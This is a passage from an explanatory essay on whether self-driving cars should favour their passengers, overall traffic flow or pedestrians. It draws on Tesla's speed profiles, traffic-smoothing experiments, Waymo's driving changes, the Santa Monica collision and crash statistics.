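| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

The software sets speed based on the profile, along with the posted limit, the speed of surrounding traffic and past data from other Teslas. But Tesla gave the profiles a larger role in the same update. In the release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, Tesla wrote, "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." A scroll wheel that had let drivers set an exact margin over the limit now switched between profiles.

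Drivers soon reported on social media that Mad Max could exceed posted limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, said it was gathering information from Tesla and that the "human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation that month. It covered 2.9 million Teslas and 58 reports of traffic violations under FSD, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports concern FSD as a whole, so they are not evidence about Mad Max in particular. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) includes the investigation in a timeline of US action that runs to October 2026 and lists no order against the speed profiles.

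European governments have pushed harder for changes to the settings themselves. Tesla owners there could set the system to drive up to 50 per cent over the speed limit, or 150 km/h on a 100 km/h road. In the autumn of 2026 Tesla cut the margin to 10 per cent and made it reset to zero at the start of every trip. Lautier reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that the German transport ministry had made the 10 per cent cap and a less misleading name conditions of its support for EU-wide approval. Sweden wants no margin at all, and France is withholding its support, citing speeding in towns. The vote will take place in December at the earliest, and approval requires 15 of the 27 member states, together representing 65 per cent of the EU's population.

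A Belgian road-safety group's test around Brussels gives some support to worries about speeding in towns. According to Lautier, Tesla's Full Self-Driving system exceeded the limit on 55 per cent of the 30 km/h stretches tested. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, reported that the system also tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal.

In the United States, Tesla is still moving towards what it thinks drivers want. Version 15 of FSD went to a first group of owners in November 2026, with wide release due in December. According to the release notes, driver monitoring will have "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles", so a driver who picks a faster profile will get a car that checks less strictly whether he is watching the road. Some drivers will enjoy that, but it has no obvious benefit for cyclists.

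### The rider's interest and the company's

Not everything a company builds into its cars serves the people inside. Many Tesla owners have said they would prefer to have the old speed setting back, so that they can choose a top speed separately from a driving style. Some say they often take over from FSD because it drives at the wrong speed. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has all but ruled out restoring the setting. According to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he called such a control an "anti pattern", meaning a bad design habit, and said that Tesla was working to fit FSD to each driver's preferences.

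Passengers also pay the fines. In Parker, Colorado, police stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver protested that he hadn't been driving. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* quotes the police reply that he was still legally responsible, and mentions a journalist whose car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone on the Standard profile. Unlike a taxi passenger, the customer here gets the ticket for a speed that the company's software chose and that he may not have wanted.

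A robotaxi has no driver to fine for speeding. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones, and the following month it opened a file to decide whether to investigate. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, describes the evidence as thin, with three videos and four incidents but no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide. If the claim is true, the speeding may have nothing to do with what passengers want, since they don't set the speed and might be either glad to arrive sooner or appalled to be speeding past a school.

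The operator's interest can also make a car more cautious than its passenger would like. A passenger late for a flight thinks about one trip, on which a crash is very unlikely. An operator with a thousand cars has to expect crashes eventually, and a bad one could shut down the whole fleet. The operator may well make its cars wait at a crossing when the passenger would rather keep going, so the pedestrian benefits from a delay that the passenger never agreed to.

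### Danger to people who did not agree to it

The main objection to a car that serves its passenger is that she gets the benefit while other people bear the danger or the delay. For example, the old setting of the European speed margin let a car drive at 45 km/h on a street with a 30 km/h limit, which saves the passenger 20 seconds over 500 metres.

Now suppose a child steps into the road. The car takes time t to react and then brakes at a steady rate a. If it was travelling at speed v, then once it has started braking, its speed at distance d from where it first detected the child is:

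$$\text{speed at } d = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - vt)}$$

A car doing 30 km/h stops in 13.3 metres if it reacts in one second and brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. A car doing 45 km/h has only just begun to brake at that point and is still travelling at 43 km/h. Even if both cars react in half a second, the faster one is still doing 39 km/h where the slower one stops. At 33 km/h, the most the new European setting allows, a car with the one-second reaction time would still reach the child at 18 km/h, and the passenger would have saved about five seconds.

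The child's parents might reasonably object that they never agreed to this. The comparison with lawyers does little to answer them, because a lawyer's opponent also has a lawyer, and a judge keeps order between them, while a child in the road has no comparable protection. Delaying other drivers raises a milder form of the same objection, since those behind a car set to Sloth did not choose that setting either.

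One answer is that almost everyone is sometimes a passenger and sometimes on foot, so a person may gain on one trip what she risks on another. The City Science group at the MIT Media Lab develops a version of this idea in *A Future-Forward Proposal for a System of Streets and Autonomous Vehicles*. The group thinks loyalty to the passenger seems natural only because people picture privately owned cars. Nobody expects a public bus to put its riders above people in another bus or on the pavement. If all vehicles were shared, whether someone was riding or walking at a given moment would be a matter of chance, and people could agree on rules that minimise harm to everyone. The group compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's original position, in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their place in it.

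But the chances are not equal, even with shared vehicles. Children walk to school, and some adults can't afford many rides. Sharing would not remove the temptation to free-ride either, because a customer with two robotaxi apps can still pick the company whose cars drive more aggressively. The idea works better as an argument for common rules than as a defence of cars that favour their passengers.

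A better answer from defenders is that nobody is proposing unlimited loyalty. The law already restricts what an agent may do for a client. Under US law, as summarised in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent must follow a client's lawful instructions but is liable for wrongfully injuring someone else, even when acting for the client. A taxi driver may take the fastest route but may not run a red light because his passenger is late. Similarly, a car could put its passenger first while obeying the speed limit and the rules on right of way. Daimler took roughly this position in 2016, when it promised to follow whatever the law and society required.

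This answer deals with the worst cases, provided that the car obeys the law. Tesla's new version raises some doubt about that. It can slow down when it detects a speed camera, and the driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. If the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car stops slowing there. A car that kept to the limit would not need this feature. It helps drivers avoid fines, but the people the limit protects get a slower car only near the camera.

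Even a car that obeys every law has a lot of freedom in how it drives. A speed limit does not determine how large a gap the car needs before pulling out of a side road. The MIT Media Lab group points out that US right-of-way laws require drivers to yield to pedestrians already in a crosswalk, but not necessarily to those waiting to cross. Where drivers don't have to yield to people who are waiting, a car that serves only its passenger can lawfully drive past a pedestrian at the kerb, and so can every car behind it.

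## The case for serving traffic as a whole

A car that does what is best for its own passenger can slow down everyone else. A driver who cuts into the next lane to gain two places makes the car behind him brake, then the one behind that, and together they may lose many times the time he saved. People who want self-driving cars to serve traffic as a whole argue that a planner should count the delay a car causes others as well as its own delay. It is hard to get human drivers to cooperate in this way, but a company can change how thousands of cars drive with one software update.

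### Two roads to the same town

The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), using carts that could take either of two roads to the same place. Left alone, the carts spread out until both roads are equally troublesome. Moving a few carts from one road to the other might make the first road much easier to use and the second only slightly harder.

Later writers gave the example simple numbers. Suppose 1,000 cars make the same trip every morning. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours when a share x of the cars uses it, so it takes 6 minutes with 100 cars and an hour with all 1,000. The short road is never slower, so drivers who care only about their own trip all take it, and everyone spends 60 minutes. For any other split, the average is:

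$$\text{average time} = x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2 \ \text{hours}$$

The average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when x is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and the other half take 60, so nobody is worse off than before.

Each car on the short road slows every other car there by a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds. When all 1,000 cars use it, a driver who moves to the long road loses no time and saves the other drivers about an hour in total. When 500 use it, a driver who moves loses 30 minutes and saves the others about 30 minutes in total, so moving more cars would not reduce total travel time.

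Selfish drivers won't keep to the even split, because anyone on the long road can save half an hour by switching. Pigou proposed taxing one of the roads. With self-driving cars, routing software could instead send each car down the long road every second day, so that everyone averages 45 minutes. But software that considers only its own passenger's time will never choose the long road while the short one is faster.

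Suppose a company tries it anyway with 100 of the 1,000 cars, sending them all down the long road. The other 900 cars now take 54 minutes, and the average falls to 54.6 minutes. A tenth of the cars have produced more than a third of the possible saving, but their own passengers still spend an hour on the road, which would probably make the service hard to advertise.

The example also assumes the number of cars stays fixed. On a real road, more people may drive if trips are quicker, which would reduce the time saved.

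### How one car can damp a traffic wave

Some jams form without an accident or roadworks. When traffic is dense enough and one driver brakes slightly, the next reacts a little late and has to brake harder, and so on until a driver further back stops altogether. The stoppage then moves backwards as cars leave it at the front and others join at the back. Traffic researchers call this a stop-and-go wave.

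A single car can damp a stop-and-go wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic around it. When the car in front speeds away, the steady car lets a gap open. When the car in front brakes for the next wave, the gap closes and the steady car brakes little or not at all. It covers the same distance in the same time, and the drivers behind it can drive more smoothly.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. Only one car could control its own speed, and a person steered it throughout. The researchers told the other drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth the traffic themselves. Waves appeared in all three experiments, after 55 to 161 seconds.

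In the first experiment, a computer held a speed that the researchers chose, slowing only when the gap ahead became too short. In the second, a trained human driver did the same job. In the third, the computer calculated the average speed itself from its last 38 seconds of driving, about one lap.

| Who held the steady speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, speed chosen by researchers | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
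| Trained human driver | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Computer, speed worked out on board | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because they compare the first stretch of waves with the best stretch under control. When the researchers tried their best speed, 7.5 metres per second, a second time in the first experiment, fuel use was 32 per cent below its level in the first wave, and the number of cars per hour was up by only 6 per cent. At 8 metres per second, slightly faster than the traffic could go, the wave came back.

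The last column of the table deserves the most suspicion. In the first experiment, the most cars per hour went round after the researchers had switched the controller off, even though a wave was forming again. Perhaps the drivers had got used to the track and sped up. The experiments are good evidence that one steady car reduces fuel use and braking, but only weak evidence that it lets more cars through.

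The human driver's result suggests that much of the benefit comes from holding a steady speed, whether a person or a computer does it. A computer is more likely to keep doing it on an everyday commute.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Drivers on a motorway can overtake or cut into the gap, which nobody can do on a single-lane ring. Several of the same researchers therefore tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022, with 100 cars in ordinary traffic. The cars were Nissans, Toyotas and a Cadillac model, and the added software controlled only their speed, so they were not fully autonomous.

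*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A central program combined reports from the test cars with commercial traffic data, which were about three minutes old, and sent out target speeds. A small computer in each car then decided how to follow the target. In 97 of the cars, it used the ordinary cruise control, setting a speed and one of three following gaps, much as a driver would with the steering wheel buttons.

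The team trained one family of controllers in simulation, by rewarding good driving at each moment. The reward works like a cost function with the sign reversed, so higher is better. In plainer labels:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - c_1 \times \text{acceleration}^2 - c_2 \times (\text{speed} - \text{target})^2 - c_3 \times \text{average fuel} - c_4 \times \text{bad gap}$$

Each c is a weight, and the last term penalises gaps that are too short or too long. The fuel term is unusual because it averages over a group of vehicles, so it includes fuel that other people's cars burn. The typical cost function given earlier had no term for the delays a car causes others.

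The designers also limited the cruise control settings for safety and for what Lee and colleagues call social acceptability, or what other drivers would tolerate. The software could not set the speed more than 15 mph below the car's recent speed or more than 5 mph above it. The highest setting was 73 mph, which let the cars go slightly over the road's 70 mph limit.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports on just one of the 100 cars, a Toyota with its own controller. Cameras along the road tracked the vehicles around it between 8 and 9 one morning. Speed variance, a measure of how unevenly traffic moves, was 50 per cent lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest in the first few hundred metres, and the oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car.

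By the same measure, variance fell by 75 to 96 per cent in the best stretches on the ring. A reduction of half is still respectable for one car on a four-lane road where other drivers could overtake it. But the comparison covers one car on one morning, and the traffic behind it may have been steadier for other reasons.

Field tests of the fleet "suggest" energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars, according to *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary on brainai-pro.pages.dev of a post by the Berkeley members of the team. This second-hand figure covers only traffic near the test cars, which is a much smaller claim than a saving for the whole motorway. The team published its full account in the journal IEEE Control Systems as *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025).

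*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses camera recordings of the same stretch of road from nine weeks of weekday mornings in early summer 2024. The 2022 fleet of 100 cars was no longer there, so the recordings can help estimate how much smoothing might save but can't confirm how much that fleet saved.

In Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's mathematicians, said that the cars "will not eliminate congestion" but would make rides steadier, cut fuel use and make the air cleaner.

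Wave damping is easier to ask of a passenger than taking Pigou's long road, because she loses little or no time and gets a smoother ride. But most of the fuel saving goes to strangers in the cars behind her, so she has little reason to pay extra for it. Lee and colleagues note that commercial systems are mostly designed for safety and comfort rather than traffic efficiency.

### Sharing out delay by declared priority

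A traffic light already serves traffic as a whole, since it holds some people back so that others can go. Mladenović (2014), in *Development of Sustainable Traffic Control Principles for Self-Driving Vehicles*, argues that traffic lights distribute waiting unfairly. Engineers time signals to keep total delay down, and they give the busier road more green time. Someone on a side road trying to reach an emergency room may therefore wait while several people on the main road drive to the shops. Mladenović, drawing on Rawls, thinks one person's urgent claim should be considered individually, not only as part of a total.

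His alternative is for vehicles that can exchange messages, and it works roughly like this:

1. For each trip, the passenger chooses a priority level, provisionally on a scale of ten.
2. Near an intersection, the cars compare levels and work out who goes first by rules that are the same for all. The rules also allow for physical differences, so a truck coming downhill goes before a car on the flat with the same level.
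3. Cars with lower priority slow down early and arrive after the others have gone through.
4. Priority credits change hands, in an amount that depends on the difference between the levels.

Everybody starts with the same number of credits, and nobody can buy more. Someone who usually travels at a low level builds up credits and can spend them when she is in a hurry. A ceiling stops people from collecting credits at quiet times to use in the rush hour, and a daily limit stops them from driving just to earn credits. There are separate emergency credits, with checks and penalties for misuse, and people with disabilities or medical conditions get more of them.

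Mladenović's rules deal with a problem in the calculation at the crossing, where official values of time gave a driver on a long journey more weight than one going to the shops. Under these rules, travellers decide how much each trip matters, but giving one trip priority means waiting on some other day.

The credits discourage exaggeration, but they do not measure need. A woman who takes two children to different schools and then visits a sick parent will run short of credits sooner than a man with one errand that can wait, although both started with the same number. Also, a car with the highest priority gains nothing while it is stuck in a lane behind lower-priority cars, unless they go through early too. Mladenović's plan to group cars with similar priorities into convoys would help, but only if the cars can find each other in time.

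He also assumes full communication between vehicles, which mixed traffic is far from having, and he leaves privacy for later, though the cars would transmit how urgent their passengers' trips are. He says that the principles can cover pedestrians and cyclists but doesn't specify what technology they would use. Until someone settles that, pedestrians have no way to declare a level of urgency or spend credits.

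### Waymo's move to assertive driving

Serving traffic meant holding back on Interstate 24, but in San Francisco Waymo has cited the good of traffic as a reason for driving more assertively. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the best-known robotaxi service in the United States. For years its cars had a reputation for extreme politeness. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it let the other go first.

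The cars' politeness caused delays. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, told the Wall Street Journal that she once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). She avoided taking Waymos downtown until their driving changed.

In June 2025, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Waymo's cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as impatient human drivers do. William Riggs, an engineering professor who went on a ride with the Chronicle, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness" than before. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that engineers had been trying out such behaviour. He said that assertive drivers are more predictable because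 they do what other people on the road expect, and that the change had made the cars safer.

In December, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, gave Bindley a reason closer to the case for serving traffic as a whole. He said cars become disruptive when they are too passive. Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which he called necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco.

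His example was a delivery truck that has stopped in the lane. The rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic. A human would go round the truck, and Waymos now do too. Suryana and colleagues put a similar puzzle to their experts, about a cyclist and double yellow lines, but the truck is an easier case because a car could be stuck behind it all morning.

Other behaviour that people described to Bindley, or that she reports herself, is harder to defend as a service to traffic:

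- Sophia Yen, driving behind two Waymos in a tunnel, watched them change lanes at the same time in a zigzag.
- A Waymo at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting for its turn, and seconds later changed lanes without signalling.
- Police in San Bruno pulled one over after an illegal U-turn.
- Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk in front of a Waymo when it began to accelerate, as soon as he was past the front of the car. He was "taken off guard".

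Cossette Drossler relayed a friend's account of a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without stopping. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop, and Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents. These are anecdotes, and a few may have innocent explanations. Still, it is telling that the happiest witness, Jeffries, was a passenger. She now takes Waymos downtown and thinks they drive at least as well as an Uber driver, though they pass so close to other cars that she sometimes notices from the back seat.

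Waymo's reasons also mix several interests. SFist says the change is meant partly to get people to their destinations sooner, which serves passengers. Expanding the service helps the company. Only the point about disruption concerns everyone else on the road, and it sounds best in public. All of these reasons may be sincere, since a car stuck behind a furniture van is bad for the passenger, the company and the traffic behind it. At Schreiber's crosswalk, though, the interests of the people in the cars conflicted with those of the person on foot.

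The published evidence does not separate these effects. Waymo's comparison of its crash record with that of human drivers is favourable, but it cannot show whether an assertive Waymo is safer than a passive one. Margines said the company's data supported him on safety, but SFist noted that it had not seen the data. Neither SFist's article nor Bindley's gives a figure for how much delay the passive cars caused or how much the new style has saved. Convincing evidence would compare the queues behind Waymos, and their near misses with pedestrians, before and after the change.

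In 2026 people complained that self-driving cars both threatened others and got in the way. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists as well as disruption to emergency services. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* describes a Waymo in Austin that straddled a road in front of an ambulance heading to a shooting. It also describes a cul-de-sac where residents, tired of Waymos circling through, put up a traffic-calming figure, after which a dozen or more of the cars jammed the street.

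Some complaints had little to do with how the cars drive. *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, describes the beeping and humming at charging lots in Santa Monica. The city and Waymo are suing each other over the noise. By August the service had reached 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept meeting situations they had not been prepared for. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that by late November Waymo had recalled over 4,400 cars and California had banned it from the state's freeways.

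The blockages don't fit Ludwick's argument well. The pile-up in Atlanta and the delay to the ambulance probably happened because the cars couldn't determine where to go, not because they drove too politely. Putting a higher weight on progress doesn't fix that. Assertiveness may well have shortened the waits behind delivery trucks, but it addresses only one of the ways robotaxis hold people up.

### People whom traffic figures leave out

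Whether assertive driving is good for traffic also depends on who counts as traffic. When Lee and colleagues chose controllers for Interstate 24, they compared fuel economy, the number of vehicles passing a point, and the average speed of all vehicles. Leaving out pedestrians did no harm there because people don't walk along interstates. On a city street, vehicle counts and average speed can improve just because pedestrians wait longer.

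Suppose 500 cars, carrying an average of 1.5 people each, and 300 pedestrians use a crossing in an hour. If the cars yield, each car loses 4 seconds on average and the pedestrians lose no time. If the cars keep going, each pedestrian waits 20 seconds for a gap.

| | Cars yield | Cars keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Total delay to vehicles | 2,000 s | 0 |
| Total delay to people in cars | 3,000 s | 0 |
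| Total delay to people on foot | 0 | 6,000 s |
| Total delay to everyone | 3,000 s | 6,000 s |

Keeping the cars going doubles the time that people lose, but an engineer who looks only at the first row will recommend it. Defenders of the traffic view can answer this well by counting delay per person instead of per vehicle. Mladenović already takes the individual as his unit. A bus with 40 people on board then counts as 40 rather than one, and the pedestrians at this crossing get priority.

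Minimising total delay favours pedestrians only when there are many of them. With fewer than 150 an hour, it favours the cars, though each person on foot still waits the same 20 seconds. Adding up delay also treats one person's five-minute wait as equal to a five-second wait for each of 60 people, though most of the 60 would hardly notice theirs. A planner could instead square each wait, in seconds, before adding them up. The single long wait would then count as 90,000 and the 60 short ones as 1,500, so the car would stop for someone who had waited a long time, even with a queue behind it.

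Counting people is also harder than counting vehicles. A car's sensors may not be able to tell how many people are in the cars behind it, and they can't detect someone who stayed at home because the road was so unpleasant to cross. If fast traffic discourages enough people from walking, the total delay at the crossing falls, which would be counted as an improvement.

Even a perfect measure of delay, per vehicle or per person, would miss what bothered Schreiber. He was already past the front of the Waymo when it accelerated, so he lost no time, while its passenger and anyone waiting behind gained a second or two.

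## The case for putting people outside the car first

Schreiber was on foot at his crosswalk, close to a heavy car that had begun to move. People who want self-driving cars to put pedestrians and cyclists first argue that the car creates the danger, while the person outside it suffers most of the harm in a collision. That person did not choose the ride and gains nothing from it.

The difference in mass explains why the harm is so unequal. Suppose a two-tonne car hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 20 mph and carries her along. They end up moving together at 19.3 mph. In a fraction of a second, she has sped up by more than 19 mph, while the car has slowed by less than 1 mph, which its passenger feels as a bump.

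Unequal harm does not by itself justify special treatment. A planner that counted everyone's injuries equally would already take more care near a cyclist than near a lorry, because hitting the cyclist would do more damage. The points about danger and consent give a stronger reason for special treatment. George Fletcher, a legal scholar, argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that someone who imposes a much greater risk on others than they impose on him should compensate them for the harm. Two drivers who meet at a junction endanger each other about equally, but a pedestrian hardly endangers the people in a car. Fletcher was writing about who pays after an accident, but the same imbalance is also a reason for the car, rather than the pedestrian, to wait beforehand.

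The claim that the pedestrian gains nothing is the weakest part of the argument, because she may have her shopping delivered by road and may ride in a robotaxi herself another day. Still, she gains nothing from this particular car arriving six seconds sooner.

### What German and European experts recommended

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission of lawyers, scientists, and industry and church representatives, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Its 20 rules appeared in the transport ministry (BMVI) report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the rules put human life before property and forbid the software to choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable crash. The commission also said that those who create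 the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

Under that last sentence, a car may not swerve into someone on the pavement to save its passenger. It is less clear whether the sentence also protects a pedestrian who is already in the road and so is arguably involved. The commission also asks designers to make cars drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, a rule that matters more for everyday driving.

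The rules were non-binding recommendations, as the law firm Bird & Bird explained in *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017). Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving turned the priority of human life and the ban on weighing personal characteristics into binding requirements, but left out the sentence about uninvolved people.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by a European Commission expert group, recommends that cars adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users instead of expecting those people to adapt to new dangers. A car might have to treat cyclists differently from drivers to protect both equally well. The group also wanted no category of road user to face more risk from self-driving cars than from ordinary driving. Its 14 members included Jean-François Bonnefon, who led the surveys on sacrificing passengers, and Mladenović, who proposed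 the priority credits. The group addressed its 20 recommendations to manufacturers and policymakers, among others, according to AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020).

Both groups asked for special care towards people outside the car, but giving them equal protection is a more modest goal than giving them priority. Under equal protection, a car could stop making allowances for cyclists once they were as safe as the people in cars.

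Britain strengthened its rules for human drivers in January 2022, when a revised Highway Code introduced a hierarchy of road users. Those in charge of vehicles that can do the greatest harm now bear the greatest responsibility to reduce the danger they pose to others. Drivers should also give way to pedestrians waiting to cross at a junction, whereas US law often protects only those already in the road.

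### What the priority changes in a planner

In the crossing example, the car kept going when the pedestrian's risk of death was 1 in a billion. Engineers could put her first by multiplying her risk by some number before adding it to the total. Any multiplier above about seven makes the car yield. With an unlimited multiplier, the car could never pass a pedestrian, so even the firmest supporters of this view have to choose a number or a rule with the same effect.

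The choice makes most difference where the planner cannot see. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 10 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The braking formula used earlier for the speeding car gives these results:

| Speed of the car | Distance covered before it brakes | Speed when it reaches the child |
|---|---|---|
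| 20 mph | 4.5 m | 4 mph |
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 18 mph |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 26 mph |

A car that starts 10 mph faster is going 22 mph faster when it reaches the child. It covers more of the 10 metres before its brakes come on, and each metre of braking then slows it less.

Hussain and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier studies and estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of dying is 5 per cent when hit at 30 km/h (19 mph), 10 per cent at 37 km/h (23 mph) and 50 per cent at 59 km/h (37 mph). By this estimate, about one in seven pedestrians hit at 26 mph would die, while a pedestrian hit at 4 mph would be very unlikely to. Brian Tefft's 2013 analysis of American crashes gives nearly the same risk at 26 mph. He also found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph runs about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph.

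Driving at 20 mph instead of 30 past 100 metres of parked cars costs the passenger less than four seconds.

A planner can also work backwards, from the distance at which someone might appear to the highest speed that still lets the car stop. A car at speed v travels vt while it reacts and v²/2a while it brakes. Setting the sum equal to the distance d and solving for v gives:

$$v = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad} - at$$

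With the same reaction and braking as before, the limit is 30 mph if the nearest hidden spot is 20 metres away, just under 20 mph at 10 metres, and 12 mph at 5. At one metre it is less than 4 mph, so a car that applied the formula strictly would pass vans at walking pace. The planner therefore also needs to estimate how likely it is that somebody is behind the van, and that estimate should be much higher outside a school at half past eight in the morning than on the same street at midnight.

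Engineers who put cyclists first could also set a minimum passing distance, instead of letting the balance of the weights determine it, and make the car wait behind the cyclist until it has that much space. The Highway Code advises at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph. Waiting is a real drawback, since following a cyclist at 12 mph for 200 metres takes 22 seconds longer than driving that distance at 30 mph.

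Putting pedestrians first means slowing early at a crossing. A car doing 25 mph can stop in 9 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, but needs 31 metres if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. A pedestrian who sees the car start to slow 31 metres away can tell that it is yielding, whereas she has to guess if it doesn't brake until the last 9 metres. People may also learn to take advantage of a car that brakes early.

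### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, described the crash in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo had dropped off its passenger by the school and turned left onto 24th Street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and ran across the road, passing between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo braked but struck her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

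In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to a model that Waymo describes as peer-reviewed, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

A difference of that size is plausible, for if both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the human only has to start about 0.3 seconds later than the car. But outsiders had trouble checking the figure because Waymo had released no video when Wessling (2026) reported on the case in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*.

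The larger problem with the comparison is that it assumes the human driver also starts at 17 mph. A careful driver who saw a line of cars letting out children might have been going slower. With steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces the square by 253 (289 minus 36), while stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 225. The same braking over the same distance would therefore have stopped a car doing 15 mph before it reached the girl. This is a rough estimate, because the published speeds are rounded and the girl was moving too. But it suggests that approaching 2 mph slower could have mattered as much as the quick reaction.

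According to the NTSB, the 15 mph zone near the school ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, where the limit was 25 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments earlier. It may have been, but the distances don't prove it. Assuming a half-second reaction time and the braking rate used above, the car began to react about five metres past the end of the zone, and ordinary acceleration after a turn could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in that space. The car's own records should show whether it broke the lower limit.

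The car was empty, which matters more to the question of whom it serves. Driving past the queue at 10 mph would not have delayed any passenger. Only Waymo, its next customer and any drivers behind could have gained from the car going faster.

NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the collision to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). This is a more useful question than whether a human would have braked later, because it covers how the car approached. The agency also planned to examine whether the system keeps to speed limits near schools and how Waymo responded after the impact.

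Neither federal investigation had published a finding by late 2026. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its March account. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report on a newer NHTSA inquiry, describes the Santa Monica case as still under investigation.

Some local people took Waymo's side. A Los Angeles Times column quotes Leonora Camner, a parent and safe-streets campaigner in Santa Monica, who thinks more Waymos, along with better street design and slower traffic, would make streets safer for children. The columnist presents this as the view of parents generally, but one campaigner is weak evidence for that.

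### Waymo's crash record by type of victim

Camner's argument has better evidence than a single collision. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault.

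| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. Even if Waymo had been lucky and would usually have 14 pedestrian crashes over that distance, the reduction would still be about 85 per cent. On these figures, Waymo easily meets the European group's condition that no category of road user should be worse off.

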